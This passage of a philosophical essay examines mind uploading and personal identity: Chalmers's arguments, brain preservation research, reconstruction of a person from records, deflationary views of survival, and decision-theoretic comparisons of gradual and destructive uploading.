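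Either the neurons or the chips would have produced the same signals without the other. The fact that the neurons did not need the chips therefore does not show which of them caused the signals, though a defender of Weber might use it to argue that the chips were only spares.

The devices in Wiley and Koene's master switch case also sit beside the neurons and then take over in an instant, but they only monitor the neurons until then. On Weber's view, Dave's survival could depend on whether someone connected the devices' outputs a month early, even though the connection changed nothing he thought or felt. That is about as hard to believe as Parfit's sacred power.

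### Vague boundaries

Weber's view also brings back the choice between a cutoff and a blend. If a high level of immanent causation preserves a person and a low level does not, then either some exact level is fatal or there is a range in which survival is indeterminate. Weber agrees that neither option is attractive, but he replies that we already have to accept one of them for trees and cars, if they can survive slow replacement but not sudden replacement. Avoiding the choice for people therefore makes Wiley and Koene's theory more complicated than his, because they would have to explain why people are an exception among material things.

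Weber suggests that survival is complete above some threshold. If so, 97 and 85 per cent in the toy model might both count as full survival, while 70 per cent might be a borderline case. He adds that the threshold itself is probably vague, so there need not be an exact percentage at which survival becomes doubtful.

This also helps with Wiley and Koene's question about fractions of people. In a borderline case, one whole person wakes up and it is unsettled whether that person is Dave, so the case need not contain 70 per cent of Dave and 30 per cent of a stranger.

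Weber has shown that selective optimism is consistent and that its boundaries are no worse than those of a tree. His case for its truth assumes that trees and cars are a good guide to people, and Chalmers questioned the same inference from ships. Wiley and Koene could accept that whether the garage has returned the same car is partly a matter of words, but deny that the same is true of Dave. They would then have to explain why Dave is so different from a car, and if they appealed to some deeper fact about persons, they would lose the simplicity that was their main reason for ignoring speed.

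## Rebuilding a person from a preserved brain or from records

Chalmers wrote that he would be happy to upload gradually rather than continue an increasingly slow biological life. But he acknowledged that gradual uploading may not arrive in his lifetime, and that perhaps no adequate form of uploading will. He therefore asked how someone who dies before uploading is available might still reach a world with superintelligent machines. They could have their brain preserved until the technology exists, or hope that a machine will one day rebuild them from the records they leave behind.

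### Reviving a brain and copying it

Cryonics means cooling a body or brain to a very low temperature soon after death, in the hope that future technology can undo the damage. If enough information survives, doctors might repair and warm the brain until it works again. Chalmers found it natural to compare this to waking from a long coma, in which case the person would survive and could then upload gradually. Alternatively, technicians might scan the preserved brain and start an upload without ever reviving it. Whether the person survives this depends on whether people survive ordinary uploading from a scan.

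The comparison with a coma is a little too favorable, because a comatose brain is alive, while almost nothing moves in a brain at −196 °C. A closer comparison is deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient and temporarily stop the circulation. The brain can fall electrically silent, yet patients wake with their long-term memories, and nobody thinks they are new people. A frozen brain is a harder case for Dainton's theory that a person lasts as long as a capacity for experience. A defender would have to say either that a brain too cold to use this capacity still has it, or that revival creates someone new.

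Much also depends on how much repair the brain needs. If connections are missing, doctors will have to infer what they were and rebuild them. With enough damage, reviving a brain becomes hard to distinguish from making a copy of it.

Chalmers also imagined that a preserved brain might yield several uploads, each made with a better scanner than the last, before doctors revive the brain itself. An optimist might treat this as fission, while a pessimist might say that only the revived person is the original. The case is awkward for the closest-continuer theory. If the first upload starts in 2100 and the brain wakes in 2150, the theory implies either that the upload is the original for fifty years and then stops being the original, or that it never was the original because of something that happened fifty years later.

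### What a preserved brain keeps

An upload from a preserved brain can have the person's memories only if the brain stores them in its lasting structure. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists whether it does. In 2024 they emailed specialists in engrams, the physical traces of memories, and people listed in the programmes of a conference on computational neuroscience. Of about 4,100 people with working addresses, 312 replied: 33 specialists (a response rate of 12.1 per cent) and 279 others (7.3 per cent).

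Several questions concerned a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. In this method, technicians pump into the brain aldehydes, chemicals that fix proteins in place by linking them together. They then add a kind of antifreeze so that the brain can be stored cold without ice forming.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections? | 70.5% agreed |
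| Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that the preserved brain holds enough information to decode at least some memories? | Median 41% |
| How likely is it that an emulation could reproduce the animal's memories, given its brain structure and recordings from other members of its species? | Median 40% |
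| How likely is this if there are also recordings from the animal's own brain? | Median 62% |

The survey's definition of an emulation is very close to Chalmers's functional isomorph, so the typical respondent in effect gave such a copy slightly less than an even chance. However, the answers about decoding memories clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, a disagreement that the median of 41 does not reflect. Oddly, emulation scored almost as high as decoding a few memories, though it presumably needs far more information. The recordings from other animals may partly explain this.

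The specialists' median estimate for decoding was 30 per cent, against 50 for the others, but with so few specialists the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, so the respondents may not be typical. The respondents' median date for the first human emulation was around 2125, which supports Chalmers's worry that uploading may not arrive in his lifetime.

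Real brains are rarely in the condition the survey assumed. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* presents a 2026 study of a method intended for people who choose physician-assisted death. The researchers preserved whole pig brains well enough to trace the connections between neurons, but they had to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. By contrast, *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a patient whose autopsy was 20 hours after her death. Pathologists then soaked her brain in fixative, and a sample still had visible synapses but also many small holes.

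Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, found that antifreeze took about nine months to soak through a whole human brain. When they rushed the process with small samples of dog brain, ice damaged the white matter. A slower procedure preserved the fine structure.

Nobody knows how to bring a brain back to life after aldehydes have fixed it. Vitrification without aldehydes leaves open the possibility of revival. It replaces much of the tissue's water with solvents, so the tissue hardens into a glass instead of forming ice crystals. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, and stored them for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and their synapses could still grow stronger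 with use, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning.

The procedure worked on whole mouse brains in only one attempt out of three, and the researchers tested slices of the rewarmed brain rather than a waking animal. They did not test whether anything the mice had learned was still there. German and colleagues also caution that their results have limited relevance to cryonics, because their experiments did not include the changes that occur around death.

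Vitrification can also shrink the brain severely. The post *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses samples from a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before his death and then went untreated for three more hours. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples had identifiable synapses and no obvious ice damage but were badly shrunken. An abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation reports that shrinkage obscured anatomical detail in rabbit brains. Partly diluting the solvent restored normal cell shapes in human samples, so some of the distortion may be reversible.

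Chalmers remarked that our views about uploading may affect the instructions we should leave for our preserved brains, and that anyone with enough money or suitable insurance can already arrange preservation. Those views also affect which preservation method to choose. Someone who believes that an upload would be them can choose aldehydes, which preserve the brain's structure better for scanning. If they believe instead that uploading is death, they should refuse aldehydes and forbid anyone to slice the brain, because they could survive only if the brain itself were revived. Anyone as unsure as Chalmers has a reason to keep both options open, but may have to accept a brain that is harder to scan.

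### Einstein from his letters

Most people do not preserve their brains, and some who plan to will die in ways that make it impossible. For them, Chalmers suggested reconstructive uploading, which would rebuild the person from records. These might include brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings, and other people's memories. He thought a superintelligence might make considerable progress with these records because human brains can be built in only so many ways, so even limited information rules out many possibilities. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might in principle produce something close to a functional isomorph of the person.

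If a functional isomorph of Einstein were built from records, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had survived. Chalmers's example is a homage to a dialogue by Hofstadter, in which Achilles and the Tortoise discuss an enormous book that describes every neuron in Einstein's brain. By following the book's instructions, a very patient reader could work out how Einstein would have replied to any remark. Hofstadter's book is a complete record of the brain, whereas Chalmers's superintelligence might have only letters, films and anecdotes.

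Chalmers expected people to judge reconstruction from a detailed brain scan as they judge ordinary uploading. He thought much the same options apply to other kinds of records.

| What survival requires | Preserved brain revived | Upload from a preserved brain | Upload from letters and recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain | Survival | Death | Death |
| Psychological continuity | Survival | Survival | Survival, if records are the right sort of cause |
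| Being the closest continuer | Survival | Survival, unless the brain is revived | Survival, if nothing closer exists and the match is close enough |

Chalmers moves too quickly from brain scans to other records. To a psychological theorist, the cause of a memory matters. A scan copies the part of the brain that stores the memory. But suppose an upload remembers a picnic only because the original's sister described it to the machine. The memory then comes from the sister's experience, and the original's own experience may have played no part. Someone could therefore reasonably accept uploading from a scan and reject uploading from testimony.

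### The identical twin

In 2010 Chalmers raised an objection to reconstruction that he left out of the 2014 chapter. If Chalmers had an exact twin, any reconstruction of Chalmers would equally be a reconstruction of the twin. If matching Chalmers were enough to make the upload Chalmers, matching the twin would also make it the twin. Chalmers and the twin would then be the same person, which they are not. It seems more natural to say that a new twin has woken up.

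A defender of reconstruction can reply that the upload came from scans of Chalmers's brain and not the twin's, so only Chalmers has the right causal connection to it, even if the two sets of scans are identical. But a technician could have both sets on identical drives and pick one at random. According to the causal reply, this choice determines which of two people wakes, although the upload will be the same in every detail either way. Chalmers found it hard to see how the choice could result in wholly different people.

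Ordinary computer storage makes the problem worse because many systems save space by keeping only one copy of identical files. If a system did this with the two scans, the remaining file would be the record of both brains, and it would be unclear whose upload was made from it.

The causal reply is still coherent, because history often settles identity when appearance cannot. If a hospital mixes up two newborns who look exactly alike, there is a fact about which baby is whose. But each baby has a body with a continuous history, whereas the upload's only link to Chalmers is the origin of a file. That link seems too weak to determine whether he survives, though its weakness would matter less if there were no deep facts about survival. This objection applies equally to ordinary uploading from a scan, so it gives no special reason to distrust reconstruction.

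### Records that fit many minds

Unlike a perfect scan, incomplete records may fit many different minds. Suppose a man spoke warmly of his brother all his life and nobody knows whether he meant it. A machine could build one upload that loved the brother and another that secretly resented him, and both would fit every letter, film and anecdote. At most one would have the man's feelings. Each independent yes-or-no question that the records leave open doubles the number of minds that fit, so a hundred such questions leave 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

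A rough calculation suggests that even a complete transcript of everything a person said could hold far less information than their brain. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day for 80 years says about 440 million words. At ten bits a word, the transcript would contain 4.4 billion bits. A human brain has at least a hundred trillion synapses, so even one bit for each would be over 20,000 times as much. Chalmers could answer that much of the wiring is common to all human brains and that many small differences do not affect the mind. Video would also add information that a transcript lacks. But even a superintelligence cannot recover facts that are neither in the records nor inferable from them.

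A preserved brain may also lack information needed to rebuild the person. According to the LessWrong post *how likely is brain preservation to work*, the main objection among the surveyed neuroscientists seems to be that static structure is not enough without recordings of brain activity. This would explain why their median estimate for emulation rose from 40 to 62 per cent when they could assume such recordings. Someone who hopes to be uploaded from a preserved brain therefore has a reason to record its activity while they are alive.

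People forget things and acquire false memories without becoming someone else, so someone who holds a psychological theory of identity can accept a few wrong guesses in an upload. But if the records are sparse, most of the upload's mind will come from the machine's data about people in general. An Einstein built from letters and photographs might be more like an actor so absorbed in the part that he believes he is Einstein than like a man waking from a coma.

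### Being chosen for reconstruction

Even if reconstruction is possible, someone has to be willing to do it. Billions of people have lived, and Chalmers was not sure that our successors would want to reconstruct all of them, or even all those who left records. He considered leaving money in a bank account with compound interest to pay for reconstruction. At 3 per cent a year, $1,000 would grow to about $370,000 in 200 years, but he doubted whether our financial system would still matter after an intelligence explosion.

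Chalmers's own strategy was to write about the singularity and uploading, which he suggested might encourage our successors to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong". They could also use his writings as records, although they would learn more from them about his opinions than about his childhood.

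## Whether survival is a deep fact

No amount of studying the identical scans of Chalmers and his twin would show whether an upload made from one scan continues Chalmers's life, his twin's, or no one's.

Dave's case is just as puzzling without a twin. Suppose a scanner destroys his brain and a computer then starts DigiDave. Suppose we also know the physical state of the brain and the computer at every moment, what caused what, and everything Dave and DigiDave think and feel. Chalmers asked whether we would then know if Dave had survived, and it seems we would not. The facts fit the hypothesis that Dave woke up in the computer as well as they fit the hypothesis that he died and a new person woke up with his memories.

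On the *further-fact view* of survival, there is still a fact about which hypothesis is true, and theorists of identity are trying to discover it, whereas on the *deflationary view* nothing is left to discover. In 2010 Chalmers did not know which view was correct, and his verdict on each form of uploading depended on which one was.

### An open question or an extra thing

Chalmers defined the further-fact view as a claim about knowledge, and it does not require a soul. Someone who holds it could think that survival consists entirely in some physical or psychological process, but that we cannot work out which one by reasoning from the other facts. A stronger claim is that reality contains something extra, such as a nonphysical self, and that Dave survives only if DigiDave now has Dave's self.

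In Chalmers's terms, type-B reductionists accept only the claim about knowledge, and entity dualists accept both claims. Type-A reductionists accept neither, which makes them much the same as deflationists. He thinks anyone who accepts the claim about knowledge should accept the second claim too, but he does not rely on this. The second claim is natural for a property dualist like him, because if experiences involve fundamental properties, perhaps the subjects of those experiences are fundamental too.

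Parfit rejected further facts about survival, partly because he thought they required selves that exist separately from brains and bodies, and he saw no scientific reason to believe in such selves. Chalmers replied that Parfit seems to accept further facts about consciousness. Chalmers could not see why selves should be less scientifically acceptable than experiences, as long as neither kind of further fact interferes with the laws of physics.

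Parfit also argued from cases in which a machine replaces only some of a person's cells. If survival were all or nothing, a single cell would have to make the difference between life and death. Chalmers answered that believers in further facts need not think survival is all or nothing. Even a nonphysical self might survive by splitting in two, as a worm or a particle might.

This reply keeps the view consistent but makes it less attractive. The idea of a deep self is appealing largely because it seems to offer Dave a definite answer about whether he will wake up. If selves can split or partly survive, he may not get one.

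### Why consciousness is different

Chalmers is confident that there are further facts about consciousness but unsure whether there are any about survival. He explains in a footnote that consciousness, unlike deep survival, is a datum. A woman with a toothache can be certain that she is in pain, and any theory has to allow for her pain. She cannot be certain in the same way that she is the person who went to bed last night, because she would have the same memory of going to bed if she had come into existence this morning with a copy of that person's brain.

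He calls the deep kind of survival *Edenic*, after an idea he first applied to colour. In his imagined Garden of Eden, an apple's redness is a basic quality spread over its surface, exactly as it looks. In our world, physicists find only a surface that reflects some wavelengths of light more than others. Similarly, Edenic survival is the basic kind of persistence we intuitively think our selves have. According to deflationists, we have never survived in this way, but we keep asking questions that make sense only if we do.

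We still call apples red even though we gave up Edenic colour. As Chalmers notes, we tend to use the word for whatever produces our colour experiences. Treating the word "survive" the same way does not settle whether Dave survives uploading from a scan. On this approach, Dave survives if he has whatever relation to his earlier self ordinarily leads us to say so, but several such relations ordinarily occur together. Dave on Tuesday has the same living brain and the same memories as Dave on Monday, with a normal causal link between them. Uploading from a scan preserves the memories and some kind of causal link, but not the brain.

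### Uploading and waking up

On the deflationary view, once we know how Dave is connected to DigiDave biologically, causally and psychologically, we know everything there is to know about whether he survives. Chalmers combined this view with pluralism about what matters. Each connection gives Dave some reason to care about a later person, but none is *the* relation of survival or has absolute weight.

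Here he disagreed with Parfit, who also rejected deep survival but thought that one psychological relation, R, is what matters. Chalmers could not see why we should privilege R once we give up on Edenic survival. A man who learns that dementia will erase nearly all his memories, and that his body will then go through a painful illness, may dread the pain even though few psychological links will remain. Parfit could answer that the dread is left over from a false belief in a deep self, but a critic could say the same about the comfort someone finds in leaving behind an upload that has his memories.

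Chalmers thinks deflation is good news for people who want to upload, mainly because of the comparison with waking up. Dave fears the scanner largely because he fears losing Edenic survival. If nobody has Edenic survival, Dave did not have it when he woke up this morning either. Waking and uploading both preserve causal and psychological links, and uploading lacks only the biological one. Chalmers allows that the biological link may have some value, but thinks the difference is "at worst a small one".

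The comparison shows that uploading cannot take from Dave something he never had. It does not show that his remaining loss is small, because pluralism alone does not determine how much weight each connection should have. Someone who gives most of the weight to having a living body can agree that there are no deep facts about survival and still think uploading is much worse than waking up. Chalmers did not argue against weighing the connections this way.

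The comparison could also suggest that we don't survive sleep. Chalmers mentioned a mixed view on which we survive in the Edenic sense while a stream of consciousness lasts, but perhaps not from one day to the next. On this view, Dave could survive uploading only if he stayed awake for it. Chalmers did not endorse the view, but was "not entirely unsympathetic" to it. In a comment under his blog post *The Singularity, Again*, Brown recalled that Chalmers had hinted in a talk that he was open to a similar Buddhist idea, that a new person wakes each day with goals continuous with yesterday's.

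The table gives Chalmers's verdicts in 2010.

| Procedure | If there are further facts about survival | If the deflationary view is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual uploading | Plausibly survival | Close to as good as ordinary survival |
| Destructive uploading | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |
| Reconstructive uploading | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |
| Gradual uploading that leaves the original alive | Plausibly survival as two people | Depends on how we value each of them |

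In the last row, a single stream of consciousness divides. On the deflationary view, BioDave probably has a stronger claim than DigiDave to count as Dave under our present values, because he has the original body. Chalmers thought we might one day revise those values and treat the two claims as equal.

Chalmers's verdict on reconstruction seems too generous. On a pluralist view, an upload reconstructed from less complete records should have less value, because it has fewer links to the original person.

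### Whether continuity leaves anything open

The first column of the table depends on continuity of consciousness. In 2010 Chalmers thought it very likely that, if there are further facts about survival, an unbroken stream of consciousness is enough for survival. He also found it plausible that once we know there is a single stream, no real question about survival remains.

In his commentary, Dainton objected that this fits badly with both views that tempted Chalmers. If continuity of consciousness settles who survives, there seems to be no further fact for us to be ignorant of. A deflationary view also seems to be ruled out, because we would have found what survival consists in.

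Chalmers answered the first half of the charge by saying that the mental facts that leave survival open are facts about single moments, such as that Dave hears a trumpet at nine o'clock. They don't include whether this experience flows into the next one. Someone could therefore know everything about each moment and still not know whether the person survives. Learning how the experiences flow together would settle the question.

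This removes the inconsistency, but the further fact is then little more than the fact that the stream continues. Chalmers also allowed that even an unbroken stream might leave the question open, as in his example of selves that swap places. Gradual fission is another example. Suppose surgeons slowly divide a man's brain while he remains conscious. He can perhaps imagine ending up as the person with the left half or the one with the right half, although the pattern of continuity is the same in both cases.

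Even so, Chalmers suggested that continuity and Edenic survival might be connected by a law of nature, much as he thinks consciousness and physical organisation are. He added that anyone who sees no gap between continuity and identity, as Dainton perhaps does, already takes a somewhat deflationary view of survival.

His answer to the second half of the charge is that a deflationist can agree that continuity is the connection we care about most, or even the one we should care about most, because its importance to us does not make it a deep fact about selves.

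Both replies work, but the first weakens Chalmers's case for gradual uploading. If continuity guarantees survival only by a law of nature, we would like evidence for that law. The upload's own testimony cannot provide it, and it is hard to see what could. Other laws are also possible. Chalmers allowed that the psychological links in destructive uploading might be enough for Edenic survival too, and thought that philosophy and science might find it hard to settle the matter. He concluded only that gradual uploading would preserve survival at least as well as destructive uploading, and quite possibly better.

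### The change from 2010 to 2012

In 2010 Chalmers reported no preference between the further-fact and deflationary views. Awret, introducing the symposium, described him as concluding that a further-fact view of identity is probably not justified. That goes beyond the 2010 article but is close to Chalmers's reply two years later, in which he was "a little skeptical" about Edenic survival and more sympathetic to the deflationary view than before.

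Chalmers had also come to distinguish two forms of deflation. On the moderate form, which he attributed to Parfit, the connections between Dave and later people still give Dave some reason to care about those people in the special way people care about their own futures. On the extreme form, the connections give him no reason to do so, and although he cares about some connections more than others, that is only a fact about him.

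*Can you be selfish without a self?*, an outline of Parfit's views, separates the question of what makes a future person me from the question of what, if anything, makes it rational for me to have special concern for that person. Moderate and extreme deflationists agree that the first question has no deep answer but disagree about the second. Moderate deflationists think the second still has a positive answer, and Chalmers came to doubt that it does.

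Chalmers argued that we care about memories, bodies and streams of consciousness largely because we take them as signs of Edenic survival. If there is no Edenic survival, he thought, our ordinary reasons for special concern lose most of their force, just as someone loses the reason to guard a concert ticket on learning that there was never going to be a concert. He found the extreme form more counterintuitive than the moderate one, but more consistent.

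Painters still had reason to care about red after physicists failed to find Edenic redness in pigments, so perhaps Dave can likewise go on valuing his connections to his later self for their own sake. But painters probably value how red looks, which did not change, whereas Dave wants to know whether he will be there to have tomorrow's experiences, and according to the deflationist this question has no deep answer. The extreme deflationist can therefore explain why the lack of a deep fact should matter more for survival than for colour. This does not prove that every reason for special concern depends on a belief in deep selves, and Chalmers said only that he was inclined towards the extreme view.

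Chalmers concluded that, if this extreme deflationary view is right, special concern for one's own future is "irrational or at best arational". An arational desire is one that reason neither supports nor condemns, like a taste for liquorice. He found that he could not give up this concern, and he expected it to keep playing a role in our lives, as other arational desires do. If people come to care about their future uploads as they care about their future biological selves, he wrote, uploading will be on a par with ordinary survival. In 2010 he had allowed that the biological connection might make ordinary waking slightly more valuable than uploading. Under extreme deflation, even that advantage depends on what people care about.

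*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses this kind of result to argue that people have a good reason to want to become posthuman only if identity is a further fact, since otherwise their survival does not matter in the way they suppose. But people who want this usually defend the technology by assuming that identity consists only of psychological or physical patterns. Chalmers can escape half of the dilemma, because he thinks gradual uploading could preserve survival even if there are further facts. If he accepts extreme deflation, however, he has to concede the other half, that a special concern to survive is not a rational reason to upload, though people might have other reasons.

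### Living without a lasting self

Chalmers wrote that one could put a pessimistic spin on deflation by saying that we never survive from moment to moment. Blackmore quoted this remark in her commentary and accepted that we never do, but she found the idea "liberating and thrilling". Chalmers credited her with expressing the extreme view nicely. Parfit had a similar reaction when he stopped believing in a separate self. In a passage quoted in *So It Goes*, he compared his earlier life to moving ever faster through a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and wrote that the walls disappeared when his view changed.

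On Blackmore's account, each human body gives rise to many short-lived selves. There may be long gaps with no self, and sometimes two selves may exist at once. Mindfulness may sustain a self for a while, and distraction may bring on a new one. Each new self inherits the body's memories, habits and opinions, so it easily imagines that it had the experiences it remembers. Partway through the article, Blackmore looks out of the window and then writes as a new self, thanking an earlier one for the coffee on the desk.

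She gave two kinds of reason for caring about later selves that will not be her. Her present self has projects, which later selves are more likely to finish if she does some of the preparation now. She also wants people in general to be happy, and she can easily help the selves who will have her body. For example, she can refuse a last glass of wine to spare a later self a headache, or do the washing up so that a later self with a headache does not have to.

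These are good reasons, but they are the same reasons we have for helping colleagues and neighbours. Suppose Blackmore could prevent a headache tomorrow either in her own body or in a stranger's, and neither headache would interfere with any project. Her reasons give her no grounds for sparing her own body rather than the stranger's. Most people would spare their own without hesitation, but on the extreme view they would have no rational basis for doing so. Her reasons therefore replace special concern for one's own future without justifying it, as Chalmers thought.

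Blackmore also seems to claim more than deflation supports. If there is no deep fact about whether the woman who finishes an article is the one who began it, there is also no deep fact that she is somebody else. Pollock (2020) defends the more even-handed view that whether a person persists is always an empty question, so we could describe the same life equally accurately as one lasting person or as a series of momentary people. Blackmore could accept this and keep her title, *She Won't Be Me*, as a useful corrective to how people usually talk.

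She doubted that uploading was likely and expected people to merge gradually with their machines. But she thought that if a machine could construct fleeting selves as a brain does, things would seem to those selves much as they seem to us. They might even be spread across a network and still imagine they were continuing individuals. She thought it more important to ask whether such beings would be happy than whether any of them would be her.

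Chalmers wrote that two other contributors, the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the AI researcher Drew McDermott, also appear to hold versions of the extreme view. Other accounts of their opinions only slightly support this. According to Awret, Prinz argued that we are doomed whether or not we are already uploads, but that we have nothing to worry about. That would make sense if concern for one's own future has no rational basis, though he may have had other reasons. At the seminar that Brown describes in *The Singularity, Again*, Prinz's two main objections concerned human extinction and the consciousness of uploads, not identity. The only view of McDermott's that Awret mentions is his doubt about whether AI can keep improving.

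### What deflation does to the case for gradual uploading

If Dave were certain of extreme deflation, he would have no self-interested reason to choose gradual uploading over a scan. Both uploads could finish his projects and look after his friends, so he might sensibly take whichever was cheaper or less likely to go wrong. Even Weber's point that gradual replacement preserves internal causation would give him no reason for special concern. On the moderate view, that preserved causation would be one more connection for Dave to weigh.

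But Chalmers was not certain, and uncertainty makes the preference for gradual uploading easier to justify. Suppose Dave thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Edenic survival exists. If it does, he gives himself a 90 per cent chance of keeping it through gradual uploading and a 50 per cent chance through destructive uploading. His overall chance of Edenic survival is then 18 per cent with gradual uploading and 10 per cent with destructive uploading. The remaining 80 per cent gives him no reason to prefer destructive uploading, since on the deflationary view gradual uploading is either slightly better or no different.

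Chalmers's move towards deflation therefore reduces the advantage of gradual uploading but doesn't reverse it. If Dave puts the chance of Edenic survival at only 1 per cent, the gap shrinks from eight percentage points to 0.4, and a modest extra risk of brain damage during 100 months of surgery could easily outweigh it. He might still dread the scanner, though on the extreme view neither that dread nor his wish to wake up tomorrow has a rational basis.

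## Why Chalmers preferred gradual uploading

Someone offered an upload has to accept or refuse it, even if they don't know whether the upload would be conscious or whether it would be them. In 2010 Chalmers leaned towards optimism about destructive uploading, but was unsure enough that he "would hesitate" before going through with it. He said he would upload if he had to choose between gradual uploading and an ever slower biological life. He was "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is survival, and confident that it is the safest form of uploading.

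Chalmers called gradual uploading the "safest" method, meaning the most likely to preserve the person if the procedure works as intended. He did not compare medical risks, which might favour a scan because a technician can correct an error in it before starting the upload, while a faulty device in a working brain harms a living patient.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

The table compares the options under the main hypotheses about consciousness and identity. The credences (degrees of belief) are invented for illustration because Chalmers gave no figures.

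| If this is true | Illustrative credence | Staying biological | Gradual uploading | Destructive uploading from a scan | Reconstruction from letters and recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only living things can be conscious | 0.20 | Survival | No conscious survivor | No conscious survivor | No conscious survivor |
| Uploads are conscious, but a person needs a living brain | 0.08 | Survival | Death | Death | Death |
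| Uploads are conscious, but a person needs an unbroken stream of consciousness, or the capacity for one | 0.24 | Survival | Survival | Death | Death |
| Uploads are conscious, and psychological continuity is enough | 0.48 | Survival | Survival | Survival | Survival, if records are the right sort of cause |

Gradual uploading does at least as well as destructive and reconstructive uploading in every row and better in the third, so in decision-theoretic terms it *weakly dominates* them. Dave can therefore rank the three without knowing how likely each row is. This explains how Chalmers could be confident about the safest method without a settled theory of identity. Adding more theories does not change the ranking. Weber's requirement of internal causation has much the same implications as the third row, and on the deflationary view gradual uploading is either slightly better than the others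 or no different.

The ranking assumes that every method ends with the same hardware. If integrated information theory is correct, a scan loaded into brain-like circuits might be conscious, while a gradual upload that ends up running entirely on an ordinary computer would not be.

Staying biological does better than any of these methods in the top two rows, at least until the body fails. Nondestructive uploading shares this advantage, because the scanned person is unharmed whichever theory is true. It is therefore the safest method in the ordinary sense, and Chalmers's claim holds only for procedures that leave no living brain. But nondestructive uploading would not give him what he wanted. The biological person would remain as slow as before, and when they died, whether they lived on as the upload would depend on the same disputed theories as in destructive uploading.

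### A worked example

Suppose Dave's credence that a functional isomorph would be conscious is 0.8. If it would be, his credence that gradual uploading preserves the person is 0.9, and his credence that destructive uploading does is 0.6. His overall chances of survival are then

gradual: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

destructive: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

These figures match the table, where gradual uploading succeeds in the last two rows (0.24 + 0.48) and destructive uploading only in the last.

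With destructive uploading, Dave has a 52 per cent chance of not surviving. Twenty points of this come from doubt that the upload would be conscious, and 32 from doubt that it would be Dave. Gradual uploading reduces the 32 points to 8 but does not change the other 20. Even if Dave became certain that gradual replacement preserves identity, his chance of survival would be only 80 per cent. If he found the argument from neuron replacement less convincing and lowered his credence that uploads are conscious to 60 per cent, his chance of survival would be 54 per cent with gradual uploading and 36 per cent with destructive uploading.

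The example also gives a rough idea of how much surgical risk Dave should accept. If the scan lost none of the information in his brain, the gradual method would be the better choice as long as its risk of killing him stayed below one in three, since 0.72 × 2/3 is 0.48. This wide margin depends entirely on the 0.24 in the third row, so someone who gives that row no credence has no reason to accept any extra surgical risk.

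### Stopping halfway to check

One of the interviewers in Epoché Magazine's *The Near and Far Out* (2022) suggested to Chalmers that going slowly has an obvious advantage, since a patient who felt pain could tell the surgeons to stop. This would help if a badly made chip caused pain, blurred the patient's vision or made their hand shake. But if chips that work perfectly cannot support consciousness, the patient's reports would stay the same, and the patient would still tell the surgeons to carry on.

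The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, considered a test much like Schneider's Chip Test, in which an implant takes over arithmetic and the patient multiplies 5 by 5. The patient might be aware of passing through 10, 15 and 20 before reaching 25, but an implant without consciousness could send the same intermediate results to the conscious rest of the brain. Putting the original tissue back would not show whether the implant had been conscious, because the patient would remember doing the arithmetic normally either way.

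Agar compared gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease, on the assumption that machines cannot think. People with Alzheimer's often discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. A patient with perfect implants would never fail, and so would have no outside sign of the loss. Gradual uploading could therefore be worse than a scan in one respect. If consciousness fades as neurons are replaced, Dave might spend years with a shrinking mind and no way to complain, while a scan would end his experience at once. But he would also have some of those years to enjoy, so it is not obvious which he should prefer.

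### Agar's wager

Agar argued that it is irrational to upload at all while we are unsure whether machines can be conscious. He called the argument Searle's Wager, after Searle's Chinese room. He modelled it on the wager of Blaise Pascal, who argued that even doubters should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Agar considered four outcomes.

| | Machines can be conscious | Machines cannot be conscious |
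|---|---|---|
| You refuse to upload | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| You upload and your brain is destroyed | You live, with radical enhancements | You are dead |

Slow replacement does not avoid the wager. Agar explicitly applied it to gradual replacement, at the point when circuits take over from the brain as the main vehicle of someone's mind. He was happy for people to replace peripheral parts, such as those that process vision, as long as they stopped well before that point. Danaher, writing for IEET, nevertheless took the wager to cover only copying from a scan.

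According to Neil Levy's *Searle's Wager* (2011), Agar argued in an earlier version that uploading is irrational if there is any chance that it means death. Levy, a philosopher, objected that this rule could not guide anyone, because too many actions, such as crossing a road, carry some risk of death. Agar came to accept that the size of the risk matters, since his wager has no infinite reward. In his 2011 article, Agar imagined someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think, and claimed that the remaining 20 per cent of doubt, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

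Whether he is right depends on the value of the two lives. Let L be the value of the biological life Dave would give up, U the value of his life as an upload, and p his chance of surviving the procedure. If death has a value of zero and Dave maximises expected value, he should upload when pU is greater than L.

| Chance of survival (p) | How many times better the upload's life must be |
|---|---|
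| 0.80 (Agar's example, with no doubt about identity) | 1.25 |
| 0.72 (gradual uploading) | 1.39 |
| 0.48 (destructive uploading) | 2.08 |

A 20 per cent doubt therefore rules out uploading only if the upload's life would be less than 1.25 times as good as the alternative, and Agar needed a separate argument for that. He began by comparing two gambles. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million have the same expected return, but most people would choose the first, because a million dollars buys much of what they want. Similarly, he thought, people who could expect long, healthy lives and learn languages easily would have few unmet desires that only uploading could satisfy. Radical enhancement might also change what they care about. He suspected that most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children as to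 learn that they would soon be unable to protect them.

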